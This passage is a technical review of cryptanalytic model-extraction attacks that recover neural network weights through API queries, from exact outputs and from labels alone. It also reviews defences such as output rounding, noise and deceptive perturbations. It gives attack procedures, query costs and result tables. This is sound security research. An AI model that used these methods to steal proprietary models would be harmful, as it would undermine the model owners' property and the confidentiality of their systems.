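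The test usually fails in deeper layers unless each layer is about half as wide as the one before, because the units that are off reduce the number of directions in which the extractor can move. Where it failed, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in the layer and checked which fitted. The number of queries stayed modest, but the computation doubled with each additional unit. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has more than 10⁷⁷.

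Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the exhaustive search with a vote over the target unit's critical points. At each one, they choose the small input change that moves this unit's sum as far as possible relative to the others, then both add it to the input and subtract it. The unit contributes to the output change in only one of the two directions, so the direction with the larger output change is probably the one that turns the unit on.

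For example, suppose the unit adds 5 to the output in the direction that turns it on, and the other units add 2 in that direction and −2 in the other. The output then changes by 7 one way and by −2 the other, and the comparison gives the right answer. If the other units add −4 and 4 instead, the changes are 1 and 4, and the answer is wrong. The other units' contribution varies between critical points, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues take the majority answer over 200 of them. At three queries per point, a layer of 256 units takes 153,600 queries, in addition to those used to recover the weights up to sign.

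More votes don't help in the last hidden layer, because each unit there affects the output through the same fixed weight at every critical point. The extractor can instead measure those weights and solve one system of linear equations for all the signs, which takes 1,025 queries for 256 units.

With these methods, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found all 2,048 signs in an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.25 million parameters in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. But they assumed the extractor already had every unit's weights up to sign, so this was not a complete extraction. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) later introduced a faster way to recover the signs.

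### Which steps need the digits

Finding bends and measuring slope changes depend on tiny differences between outputs. With a step of ε = 10⁻⁶, the three finite differences in the example above are 0.000006, 0.000012 and 0.000003. Rounding the API's outputs to five decimals would destroy the ratios between these differences.

In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja list the numerical scales the 2020 attack uses. The attack treats the output as linear along a segment if its value at the midpoint is within about 10⁻⁸ of the average of its values at the two ends. Around a critical point, it takes steps of about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. To measure a difference of around 10⁻⁶ to five digits, the extractor needs outputs that are correct to about 10⁻¹¹. A 64-bit output near 1 is precise to about 10⁻¹⁶, which is enough, but a 32-bit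 one is precise only to about 10⁻⁷. Larger steps would need fewer digits, but they are more likely to cross another unit's boundary, and then the other contributions no longer cancel. Rounding stops the original attack but not every modified version of it.

Deeper networks require more precise weight estimates because errors in one layer grow in the next. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, finite differences gave first-layer weights accurate to about 10⁻⁶. Errors of that size grew to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which could make the third impossible to recover. To refine the weights, they used the rough estimates to predict each unit's critical points and searched nearby for the real ones. They then solved for the weights again, using the fact that the unit's sum is exactly zero at each real critical point. This reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

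Other steps work with less precise numbers. Carlini and colleagues match partial solutions from the same unit with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. The search through sign combinations requires a lot of computation but little extra precision.

### What the attacks cost

The geometric idea predates these attacks. In 2019, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, by Milli and colleagues, described a method for networks with one hidden layer, but it required an API that returns gradients, the slopes of the output along every input. One gradient on each side of a bend gives a unit's whole weight vector up to sign and scale, however many inputs there are. Jagielski and colleagues instead estimated the slopes from ordinary outputs, which required extra queries for each slope.

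Rolnick and Körding (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, also worked from outputs alone. They used the fact that the boundary of a deeper unit changes direction where it meets the boundary of an earlier one. Their theory covers deep networks, but their implementation recovered only the first two layers. Carlini and colleagues compared the three output-only methods on small networks. In the table, 784-32-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 units and one output:

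| Network | Method | Queries | Queries per weight | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 301,000 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 602,000 | 24 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 12 | 0.3 |
| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 million (2^21.5) | 30 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 20,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
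| 10-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 312 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | Rolnick and Körding | 34 million | 54,000 | failed in ten attempts |
| 10-20-20-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 140,000 | 227 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 228,000 | 206 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 371,000 | 92 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

(The paper gives the 10-20-20-1 network 420 parameters, but its layers have 620 weights, and the figures per weight here use 620.)

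According to the paper's abstract, the attack needs 100 times fewer queries than earlier work. This is roughly true for the deeper networks, where it used 64 and about 240 times fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's attack. On networks with a single hidden layer, it used 2 to 2.5 times as many queries as theirs but produced a more precise copy. It extracted the 784-128-1 network in under an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸ on any input in the tested range.

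The copies worked better than one would expect from the errors of 0.3. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the first layer to an average of 23 binary digits, but roughly one slope estimate in 10,000 failed, which made one weight, and the bias calculated from it, badly wrong. Even so, their copies with 100,000 parameters gave the same label as the target on 99.98% of the test images. Keeping the extracted first-layer weights and fitting the remaining parameters by gradient descent extended the method to a network with 400,000 parameters, with 99.31% agreement, using 4.8 million queries.

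Each query to these networks returns a single 64-bit number, so by the counting argument no method can use much less than one query per weight. Twelve queries per weight is about as close to the minimum as the 650-query extraction of the softmax classifier was.

An extractor learns more from each query when the API returns several exact outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found that this makes sign votes more reliable, because other units are less likely to mask the target unit in all the outputs at once. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) also uses multiple outputs when recovering the weights up to sign. Returning exact probabilities instead of logits doesn't prevent these attacks, because the log-ratios of the probabilities equal the differences between logits, which are also piecewise linear.

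### Unknown layer sizes and other activation functions

Nearly all of these attacks assume that the extractor knows the number of layers and the number of units in each. Shen, Chen and colleagues recover both, along with the weights, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026). They guess that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and for each guess they recover the layer and start on the next.

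Suppose the layer has 20 units and the extractor guesses 22. It has included two spurious units, assembled from deeper critical points or numerical errors. These don't affect the real output, so every weight vector in the next layer ends in two zeros, and subtracting two from the guess gives 20. If the guess is too low, the equations omit some real units, and different critical points of the same next-layer unit generally give conflicting solutions without the shared zeros.

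In networks whose layers never get wider, the sign test also checks the guessed number of units. If the guess is right, exactly one of the two opposite input changes leaves the output unchanged, and if it is too low, neither does. Shen and colleagues recognise the last hidden layer by the fixed weights that connect it to the output. Repeating the recovery for every guess makes the effort grow in proportion to the layer's width, but hiding the layer sizes does not by itself prevent extraction. Their complete attack succeeded on networks with and without widening layers.

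The attacks depend on the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its sum. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their method also works for other functions made of straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no critical points. Fefferman proved in 1994 that the exact outputs of a sigmoid-type network over all inputs determine its layer sizes and weights, apart from trivial rearrangements, but his proof doesn't give a practical way to recover them with a limited number of queries.

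### Conditions that deployed models rarely meet

The complete extractions described here involved networks with at most a few hundred thousand parameters in one hidden layer, or a few thousand spread over two or three. The extractors could also send any real numbers as inputs. An API for 8-bit images allows only 256 values per pixel, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range, about 4,000 times larger than a step of 10⁻⁶. The line search can go far outside the normal range too. An analysis by Milli and colleagues suggests following a line in both directions for up to 128², or 16,384, times the length of its direction vector to cross the boundaries of all 128 units with high probability.

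Extraction is tractable because the extractor can choose the inputs. Blum and Rivest showed that if the inputs are fixed in advance, it is NP-complete even to decide whether some network with two layers and three units fits the given answers. An extractor who can place queries on either side of a bend avoids that problem. The network's units must also switch on and off. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that the search may miss a unit that almost never switches, although a copy that treats it as permanently on or off will be nearly the same function. Networks with deliberately hidden regions, like the one that is zero outside a small box, remain hard to extract at any precision.

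A production language model doesn't meet most of these conditions. Its users send tokens, which are discrete, so they can't change an input by a millionth. Its attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and its normalisation layers divide by such a quantity, so the output wouldn't be piecewise linear even if every activation function were. Many language models also use smooth activation functions. BERT and GPT-2 already used one called GELU when Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that all state-of-the-art models used ReLU or piecewise-linear generalisations of it.

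The API typically returns text, perhaps with a few log-probabilities, rather than 64-bit logits. Even at 12 queries per weight, the best rate in the table, a model with 7 billion parameters would take 84 billion queries. However, a different method has recovered the language model's last layer, which is linear, from logits.

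## Recovering a neural network's weights from labels alone

Most small changes to an input leave its hard label the same, so an extractor who sees only labels can't measure the small output changes that exact-output attacks use. Chen and colleagues note that the main papers on exact-output extraction all described returning only labels as a defence. In 2024, Chen and colleagues published the first attack that recovers a network's weights from labels, and faster attacks followed.

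### What labels can't determine

As with a linear classifier, labels don't reveal the overall scale of a network's logits or any amount added to all of them, even if that amount varies with the input. Ito and colleagues give the example of an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Adding 7x − 3 to every logit, for instance, changes no label. For a two-class network with a single output and a threshold at zero, labels leave only the scale unknown, so Chen and colleagues count a copy as equivalent if its output is a fixed positive multiple of the target's.

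With only one input, labels also hide almost everything else about the network. Suppose the API for the earlier network, f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 1, answers "yes" when f(x) is above 2 and "no" otherwise. To the right of the bend at 0.5, f(x) = 6x − 2, which passes 2 at x = 2/3. Bisection finds that threshold to as many digits as the extractor wants, but it can't locate the bend, because the answer is "no" on both sides of 0.5. The network 30·ReLU(x − 0.6), which bends at 0.6, and the straight line x + 4/3, which has no bend, also reach 2 at x = 2/3 and give the same label as f for every input.

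### Why a second input helps

Now give the network a second input:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + 1 − ReLU(x₂)

The API returns "positive" when this is above zero. For positive x₂, that happens exactly when x₂ is less than 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + 1, so the decision boundary is the graph of the one-input function. The boundary is flat at x₂ = 1 until x₁ = 0.5, then rises with a slope of 6. An extractor who fixes x₁ at 0.75 and bisects on x₂ between 0 and 4 finds the boundary at 2.5, which is the one-input function's value there. Forty labels locate it to within 4 × 10⁻¹², so they can replace one exact output.

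The corner at (0.5, 1) is a dual point, an input that lies on the decision boundary and is also a critical point of some unit. The boundary can bend only where it crosses a unit's critical hyperplane, the surface on which that unit's sum is zero. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore find critical points where the boundary bends, but not critical points in general.

### Chen and colleagues' attack: the flat pieces

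The 2024 attack uses the flat pieces of the boundary rather than its corners. On a flat piece, the network behaves like a linear classifier, and line searches similar to those for linear models recover that classifier's weights up to scale. These weights combine the contributions of all the units that are on. If only one unit in a layer is on, and every unit in the previous layer is on, they contain just that unit's weights and weights from layers the extractor already knows. For a network with n hidden units, n + 1 such flat pieces determine all the parameters, provided they all occur on the boundary.

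Labels don't show which units are on, so the extractor has to guess:

1. Bisect along random lines to find boundary points. Chen and colleagues tried 8 × 2ⁿ lines.
2. Measure the combined weights at each point and discard duplicates.
3. Pick n + 1 pieces, assume that they are the right ones, and solve linear equations for the weights and biases, guessing one sign per layer.
4. Repeat for every other choice of pieces, reject copies that contradict the measurements, and keep the one that agrees with the target on the most random inputs.

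With d inputs, k hidden layers and a bisection precision of ε, the number of queries grows as d·2ⁿ·log₂(1/ε) and the computation as n·2^(n² + n + k). Four units in one layer give about 8 million for the second expression, and 20 units give about 10¹²⁸. Later papers often describe the query count as polynomial, but by Chen and colleagues' own analysis it doubles with each added unit. Their experiments stopped at four hidden units, and the attack works only on two-class networks:

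| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-2-1, trained on pairs of digits | 1,573 | 1.3 million | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3072-2-1, trained on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes | 6,149 | 5 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1024-2-2-1, random weights | 2,059 | 5.9 million | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2048-4-1, random weights | 8,201 | 12 million | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25120-4-1, random weights | 100,489 | 107 million | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

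CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every attack finished within several hours on a single processor core, and the copies of the random-weight networks gave the right label on all one million random inputs. For the 2048-4-1 network, bisecting to 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻¹² took only 14% more queries and reduced the largest error from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

### How dual points give a unit's weights

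In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) avoided the guessing by working from dual points, the corners where two flat pieces of the boundary meet. To measure the normal vector of each piece (the direction at right angles to it), the extractor takes a small step along one input and bisects along another to get back to the boundary. The ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of two components of the normal vector, so each normal vector takes d − 1 bisections for a network with d inputs.

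Each normal vector points along the network's gradient, which lists the output's slope along each input. With several classes, the relevant output is the difference between the top two logits. When a unit switches on, the gradient changes by a multiple of the unit's weights, so an extractor with exact outputs can recover the weights from that change. Labels give the direction of each gradient but not its length, so an extractor with only labels knows just that the weights are some combination of the two normal vectors.

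The unit in the exact-output example has weights (2, −4, 1) and outgoing weight 3. Suppose the gradient at one of its dual points is (1, 0, 0) with the unit off and (7, −12, 3) with it on. In any combination of these two vectors, the second component is −4 times the third, so w₂ = −4w₃. At another of the unit's dual points, where the other units contribute differently, the gradients are (0, 1, 0) and (6, −11, 3). In any combination of these, the first component is twice the third, so w₁ = 2w₃. Together the two equations give (2, −4, 1), up to sign and scale.

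For a network with d inputs, one dual point gives d − 2 equations, one fewer than needed to determine a unit's weights up to scale. With CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, two dual points give thousands more equations than needed. These equations are almost never consistent unless both points belong to the same unit, so the extractor can sort dual points by unit without seeing inside the network.

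### The polynomial-time attack

Carlini and colleagues find a dual point by locating two nearby points on the decision boundary and following the straight line through them until the boundary bends away. They collect many such points, compare them in pairs, group them by unit and solve for each unit's weights. For deeper layers, they first pass the points and normal vectors through the layers they have already recovered. As with exact outputs, they need several points per unit to recover every weight.

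With only labels, the extractor can't determine signs by the vote used with exact outputs, because that vote compares the sizes of output changes. It compares distances instead. From a dual point, it walks along the boundary in both directions and measures how far it is to the next bend that comes from a later layer. When the target unit is on, the later units' inputs usually change faster, so one of them switches sooner. To estimate the difference roughly, suppose a step changes the target unit by ε and each of the other units in its d-unit layer by about ε/√d. The other units' changes form a vector of length about ε, and including the target unit increases the length to about √2·ε. The next bend should therefore come about 1.4 times sooner, and the measured ratio averaged 1.2. In the last hidden layer, which has no later units, the extractor measures the distance to another class's boundary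 instead.

A single comparison can be wrong, so the attack takes a majority vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(1/α) / (2δ²) votes are enough, where α is the tolerated risk of error and δ is how far the winning share exceeds one half. For 99% confidence, about 920 votes are enough if the winning share is 55%, and about 100 if it is 65%.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden units, in three layers of 256 and one of 64. Its accuracy was 52%, which is typical of this simple type of network. They recovered the weights up to sign, usually to 18 or more binary digits. This took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with a graphics processor. Finding the signs took about 8.5 hours. All 832 were correct, though 13 units needed a second round of votes.

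These times leave out much of the work. The program computed normal vectors from the target's real weights instead of measuring them with labels, and it started each layer from perfect copies of the earlier ones. The sign stage also used dual points and normal vectors supplied in advance. The 16 hours exclude the grouping, which by the paper's estimate would take weeks if done by simple pairwise comparison of a million dual points. The experiment showed that each stage can work on a network of this size, but it was not an extraction from labels alone. The paper gives no total query count.

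### Units that almost never switch

The attack is polynomial only if a reasonable number of queries is enough to find dual points for every unit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't recover a unit that doesn't affect the shape of the decision boundary, but thought such units unlikely in normally trained networks. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue that these units become a serious obstacle as networks get deeper.

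Their argument starts from the fact that a unit has dual points only where it switches. In the two-input network above, ReLU(x₂) has none, because it switches at x₂ = 0, where the label is positive on both sides, and stays on along the whole boundary. In deeper layers, a unit may never switch, because its inputs are ReLU outputs and can't be negative. For example, a unit that computes h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.1 from two such outputs never falls below 0.1. Other units can switch, but only in a tiny part of the input space.

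Ito and colleagues looked for these units in trained networks with high accuracy. Some units kept the same state under many queries, and the number of queries needed to see certain units switch grew exponentially with depth. The copy can omit units that are always off, because their output is zero. Units that are always on, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, pass their weighted sum to the next layer. If the extractor leaves one out, the inputs calculated for the next layer are wrong and the attack can't continue correctly. It can take exponentially many queries to see an almost persistent unit switch, and a persistent unit never switches.

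Cross-layer extraction recovers the missing information from the next layer. A persistent unit is linear because its ReLU never changes the value it receives. Suppose the unit computes w·h + b from the previous layer's outputs h, and a unit in the next layer multiplies the result by v. The next unit then behaves as if it had weights v·w connected directly to h. Its dual points reveal those weights and are easier to find than the persistent unit's.

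The copy may have different weights from the target, but it gives the same outputs as long as the persistent units stay active and the dead units stay inactive. If inputs that switch these units are exponentially rare, so are the inputs on which the copy is wrong. The objection therefore refutes the claim that exact recovery always takes polynomial time, but an attacker can still obtain a nearly equivalent copy.

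### What changed in 2026

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) made grouping dual points much faster in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. They calculate an approximate weight vector from each dual point. In wide layers this vector is nearly parallel to the unit's real weights, so one inner product shows whether two dual points match. Grouping 2,000 dual points took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the earlier method.

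An attack using only labels recovered, up to sign, the weights in the first two layers of a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. The first layer took about 21 million queries and three minutes, and the second took 1.8 billion queries and 4.2 hours. The attack also recovered 26 of the 64 units in the third layer, using 4.9 billion queries over 6.6 hours.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many queries the CIFAR-10 network would take. The second layer of the 64-input network took about 300,000 dual points, at some 6,100 queries each. Measuring the two normal vectors at a dual point took 126 bisections, or just under 50 queries per bisection. At that rate, one dual point in a network with 3,072 inputs would take about 300,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues found that later layers could need millions of dual points, which would mean hundreds of billions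 of queries. This estimate is probably too high, because an extractor who already knows the first layer could measure fewer components. Chen, Tang and colleagues report only 7.2 million queries for each of the CIFAR-10 network's first two layers, but their program computed the normal vectors from the real weights instead of measuring them.

Ito and colleagues themselves addressed the objection about persistent units in 2026, when they built cross-layer extraction into a complete label-only attack. Faster grouping doesn't address it, because the extractor still has to find dual points for each unit. They also replaced the walks along the boundary with a sign test that usually needs no extra queries. When a unit is on, its weights form part of the boundary's normal vector, with a coefficient that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The angle between the weights and the normal vector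 therefore varies more from one dual point to the next than when the unit is off. With 50 dual points per unit and a correction for distortion in deeper layers, this test found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 of a digit classifier.

Only two of the 512 units in those four layers were persistent or dead. Such units can be rare in a trained network, but a single persistent one is enough to stop the original attack.

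The complete attack worked on digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. It recovered every unit except those that were dead or almost dead, and the copies gave the same label as the target on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. This is good evidence that cross-layer extraction works despite persistent units in small trained networks. But the targets had at most 96 hidden units, and agreement on random inputs doesn't show how well the copies classify real images. Carlini and colleagues later added a full label-only extraction to their paper. Its target, as Ito and colleagues point out, was an artificial network whose weights didn't come from training, so the result provides little evidence about how often persistent units occur in practice.

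*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that works the same way for exact outputs and labels. It recovers the architecture of convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at many positions in an image. Critical points and dual points both give a unit's weights up to scale, so any step that uses only those weights works with either type of output. For example, if a unit has non-zero weights only in a 5 × 5 patch, the kernel is 5 × 5, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives its step size. The attack recovered every tested architecture exactly in both settings, with few additional queries. But it starts from weights that another attack has recovered, so with labels it still depends on finding dual points.

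### Exact outputs and labels side by side

The closest comparison is on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for recognising digits, in a version with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Its convolutional layers have 2,550 weights, excluding biases. The attack by Chen, Tang and colleagues used 13 times as many queries to extract these layers from labels as an earlier attack used with exact outputs. A single bisection can take nearly 50 labels, so the ratio would probably be higher if both attacks used the same algorithm.

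The gap is wider elsewhere, partly because dual points are scarcer than critical points. The label-only attack can use a unit's critical hyperplane only where that hyperplane meets the decision boundary.

In every row of the table, the extractor knows the architecture, can send any real numbers as inputs, and attacks a ReLU network that computes with high precision. Labels have no digits to round, but the bisections need inputs that can be adjusted in very small steps. With 8-bit pixels, each bisection would stop after eight steps.

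| Target | Exact outputs | Labels alone | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, convolutional layers | 164 million queries, 42 hours, largest error 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 billion queries, 13 hours, largest error 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Different algorithms; times from separate papers |
| One hidden layer, about 100,000 parameters | 784-128-1: 3.0 million queries, under an hour | 25120-4-1: 107 million queries, several hours on one core | 128 hidden units against 4; 784 inputs against 25,120; random weights in the label-only target |
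| Small networks with several hidden layers | 80-40-20-1: 371,000 queries, 92 per weight | First two layers of 64-64-64-64-64-10: 1.8 billion queries, about 224,000 per weight | Whole network against two layers; signs recovered only with exact outputs; one output against ten classes |
| Signs only, in CIFAR-10 classifiers | 2,048 signs in 32 minutes | 832 signs in 8.5 hours | 256 cores and weights known up to sign in both; eight hidden layers against four; dual points and normal vectors also supplied to the label-only attack |

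## Rounding and perturbing the scores

A provider can return scores that are less precise than exact outputs but more detailed than bare labels, by rounding them to a few decimals or altering them on purpose. Either change introduces an error into every equation the extractor solves.

### From a rounded score to a wrong weight

For logistic regression, the extractor turns a score p into a logit with t = ln(p / (1 − p)). The derivative of this function is 1 / (p(1 − p)), so a small error dp in the score becomes an error in the logit of about

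dt ≈ dp / (p(1 − p))

Rounding to two decimals moves a score by at most 0.005. That changes the logit by up to 0.02 at p = 0.5, about 0.06 at 0.9, and about 0.5 at 0.99. The error grows as the score approaches 0 or 1 because the sigmoid is almost flat there, so a wide range of logits gives nearly the same score. A score above 0.995 becomes 1.00, which corresponds to an infinite logit, so the extractor can't use the equation.

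In the earlier example with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, the API returned 0.6225, 0.9241 and 0.3775. Rounded to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, these scores give logits of 0.490, 2.442 and −0.490. The recovered weights are about (1.95, −0.98), and the bias is about 0.49. Most of the error in the first weight comes from the score of 0.92, whose logit is off by 0.058, while the other two logits are off by 0.010. The copy would still give the same label as the original model for nearly all inputs. Its boundary crosses the first axis at −0.251 instead of −0.250.

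An extractor who wants exact weights can look for inputs where the rounded score changes. For example, the rounded score changes from 0.62 to 0.63 where the true score is 0.625, which corresponds to a logit of 0.5108. With x₂ = 0, bisection finds this change at x₁ = 0.0054, and the equation at that point has no rounding error. Each further decimal place of precision takes as many queries as it does with labels. A label is in effect a score rounded to a whole number, so it changes only at 0.5, where the logit is zero. Even scores rounded to one decimal place change at several values (0.05, 0.15 and so on), which lets the extractor find the scale of the weights, something labels don't reveal.

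With more classes, rounding causes the most problems when probabilities are small. At two decimals, the fox photograph's scores of 0.800, 0.178 and 0.022 become 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the logit difference between fox and cat comes out as 3.69 instead of 3.6. At one decimal, cat's score is 0.0, which has no logarithm. Fitting a copy with an optimiser avoids this problem, because the usual loss function accepts zeros as targets.

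### Rounding in regressions and trees

Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on their softmax regressions. At the time, BigML returned five decimals and Amazon 16 significant digits. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on extraction. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still produced far better copies than adaptive retraining on labels with the same number of queries.

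Scores help to identify the leaves of a decision tree, and rounding them makes more leaves indistinguishable. For example, scores of 0.9124 and 0.9137 both become 0.91 at two decimals. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the incomplete-input attack on classification trees with rounded scores. Rounding did not affect the attack on the tax and email-importance trees until the scores were reduced to two decimals. For the other trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack.

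Rounding the confidence scores did not affect trees that predict a number, since each leaf's prediction is itself unique. A provider could round the predictions too, but that might hurt honest users more than less precise confidence scores would.

### Rounding a network's output

Much less rounding should be enough to stop the exact-output attacks on ReLU networks, because they rely on far smaller differences. Noman and colleagues tested this in a student project for an MIT course. They used very small networks, with 10 to 80 inputs and 10 to 40 hidden units, and trained them only briefly on random data.

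Each output was rounded to a multiple of s = 2^(1 − N), where N is the number of bits. At 32 bits, s is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the average output changed by only about one part in 10¹⁰. The original attack succeeded in eight of nine runs at 64 bits but failed in all nine at 32 bits. Rounding the stored weights was much less effective. The original attack still worked almost perfectly with 16-bit weights, because the network was still piecewise linear and the API returned its output in full.

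Noman and colleagues then adapted the attack to measure slopes over wider steps. To estimate the slope at x in a direction d, the extractor queries x + Rd and x − Rd and counts how many rounding levels, L, separate the two answers. The estimate is

slope ≈ L·s / (2R)

Rounding changes each of the two answers by at most s/2, so their difference is off by at most s, and the slope by at most s/(2R). Doubling R halves this last bound.

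For example, suppose the network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 1 returns its output rounded to two decimals. Its slope is 6 to the right of its bend at x = 0.5. An extractor can estimate the slope at x = 0.8 by querying 0.8 − R and 0.8 + R. With R = 0.001, the outputs are 2.79 and 2.81, so the estimate is 10, and rounding can cause an error of up to 5. With R = 0.2, the outputs are 1.60 and 4.00, so the estimate is 6, with an error of at most 0.025. With R = 0.6, the lower query is past the bend, and the estimate falls to 4.5. The extractor can detect this by querying the midpoint, where the output is 2.80, while the average of the outputs at the two ends is 3.70.

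The adapted attack widens the step until the answers are at least 64 levels apart, which keeps the slope's relative error below about 1.6%. If the midpoint check fails, it halves the step. It measures the slope along every input at many points on a line and subtracts neighbouring measurements to find the changes in slope. It then calculates the units' weights from these changes, as the original attack does.

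The method stops working when the rounding is so coarse that a wide enough step no longer fits between two units' boundaries. For networks with one hidden layer, this happened between 18 and 16 bits:

| Network | 20 bits | 18 bits | 16 bits | 14 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-10-1 | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 40-20-1 | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

According to the abstract, every run at 18 bits or more succeeded, but the results show one failure at 18 bits. The criterion for success was also loose, since a copy counted if its average error was less than half the average size of the target's output. The best copies at 32 bits had relative errors of about 10⁻⁴, much larger than those of the original attack on exact outputs.

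Rounding also raised the number of queries needed. Extracting an 80-40-1 network at 32 bits took 7.7 million queries, about 2,400 per weight, and the copy had a relative error of 12%. With exact outputs, the original attack had extracted a slightly larger network using 92 queries per weight.

Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding to 16 bits or fewer is safe, with an output error of about five parts per million, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack succeeded at 16 bits and even at 8 (roughly two decimals), with relative errors of 11% to 12%. One run isn't enough to establish that deeper networks are easier to extract from rounded outputs, but it means the threshold of 16 to 18 bits may not apply to other networks.

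*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the project and the label-only attacks, and concludes that limiting output precision doesn't generally prevent extraction.

Low-precision arithmetic inside the model is a separate obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that these attacks typically rely on 64-bit computation. It rules them out for its own larger convolutional networks, partly because those networks compute with 16 bits. At that precision, every layer introduces rounding errors, so the network is no longer exactly piecewise linear.

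### Random noise and averaging

A provider can also add random noise to each score. If the noise is independent from one query to the next and averages zero, an attacker can reduce it by repeating the query and averaging the answers. The average of n answers has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.05, 100 repeats reduce the error to 0.005 and 10,000 reduce it to 0.0005.

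Averaging out the noise takes 100 times as many queries for each further decimal place, whereas bisecting on labels takes only a few more. An extractor that needs high precision does better to ignore noisy scores and bisect on the labels, if those are free of noise. The original attack on ReLU networks needs outputs correct to about 10⁻¹¹, so noise of only 10⁻⁵ would require repeating every query about 10¹² times. As with rounding, wider steps would reduce the precision needed.

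Random rounding, a form of noise, can reveal more than ordinary rounding. Suppose the API rounds 0.9241 up to 0.93 with probability 0.41 and down to 0.92 with probability 0.59. The average answer is then 0.9241, which an extractor can estimate to within roughly 0.00005 by repeating the query about 10,000 times. Ordinary rounding returns 0.92 every time. Noman and colleagues make the same point about random rounding and independent noise, though they didn't measure how many queries averaging would take.

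The provider can stop an extractor from averaging out the noise by repeating a query if the noise depends on the input, for example if it is calculated from the input and a secret key. The same query then always gets the same answer. But if a tiny change to the input produces new noise, the extractor can average over nearly identical inputs instead. Giving neighbouring inputs the same noise prevents this, but it doesn't protect a simple model such as logistic regression. An extractor who fits a few dozen weights to the answers for thousands of widely spaced inputs averages out any errors that have no pattern across the input space. To make the copy inaccurate, the provider has to distort the scores systematically.

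Noise added during training to protect the training data does not necessarily prevent extraction of the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a learning algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. It satisfies differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee, because it reveals nothing about the data, but an extractor can still recover the weights by solving the usual equations.

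### Scores designed to mislead a copy

Several defences distort the scores systematically so that a neural network trained on them learns the wrong thing. One of the first was the reverse sigmoid, which Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, designed to leave the top class unchanged. It replaces each probability yᵢ with

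ŷᵢ = α·(yᵢ − β·(σ(γ·σ⁻¹(yᵢ)) − ½))

Here σ is the sigmoid and σ⁻¹ its inverse, β sets the strength of the distortion, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results so that they sum to one. With two classes, β = 1 and γ = 0.2, true scores of 0.76 and 0.999 both come out as 0.70, so the extractor can't tell from the answer which was the true score. With K classes, up to 2^K different sets of true scores can produce the same answer.

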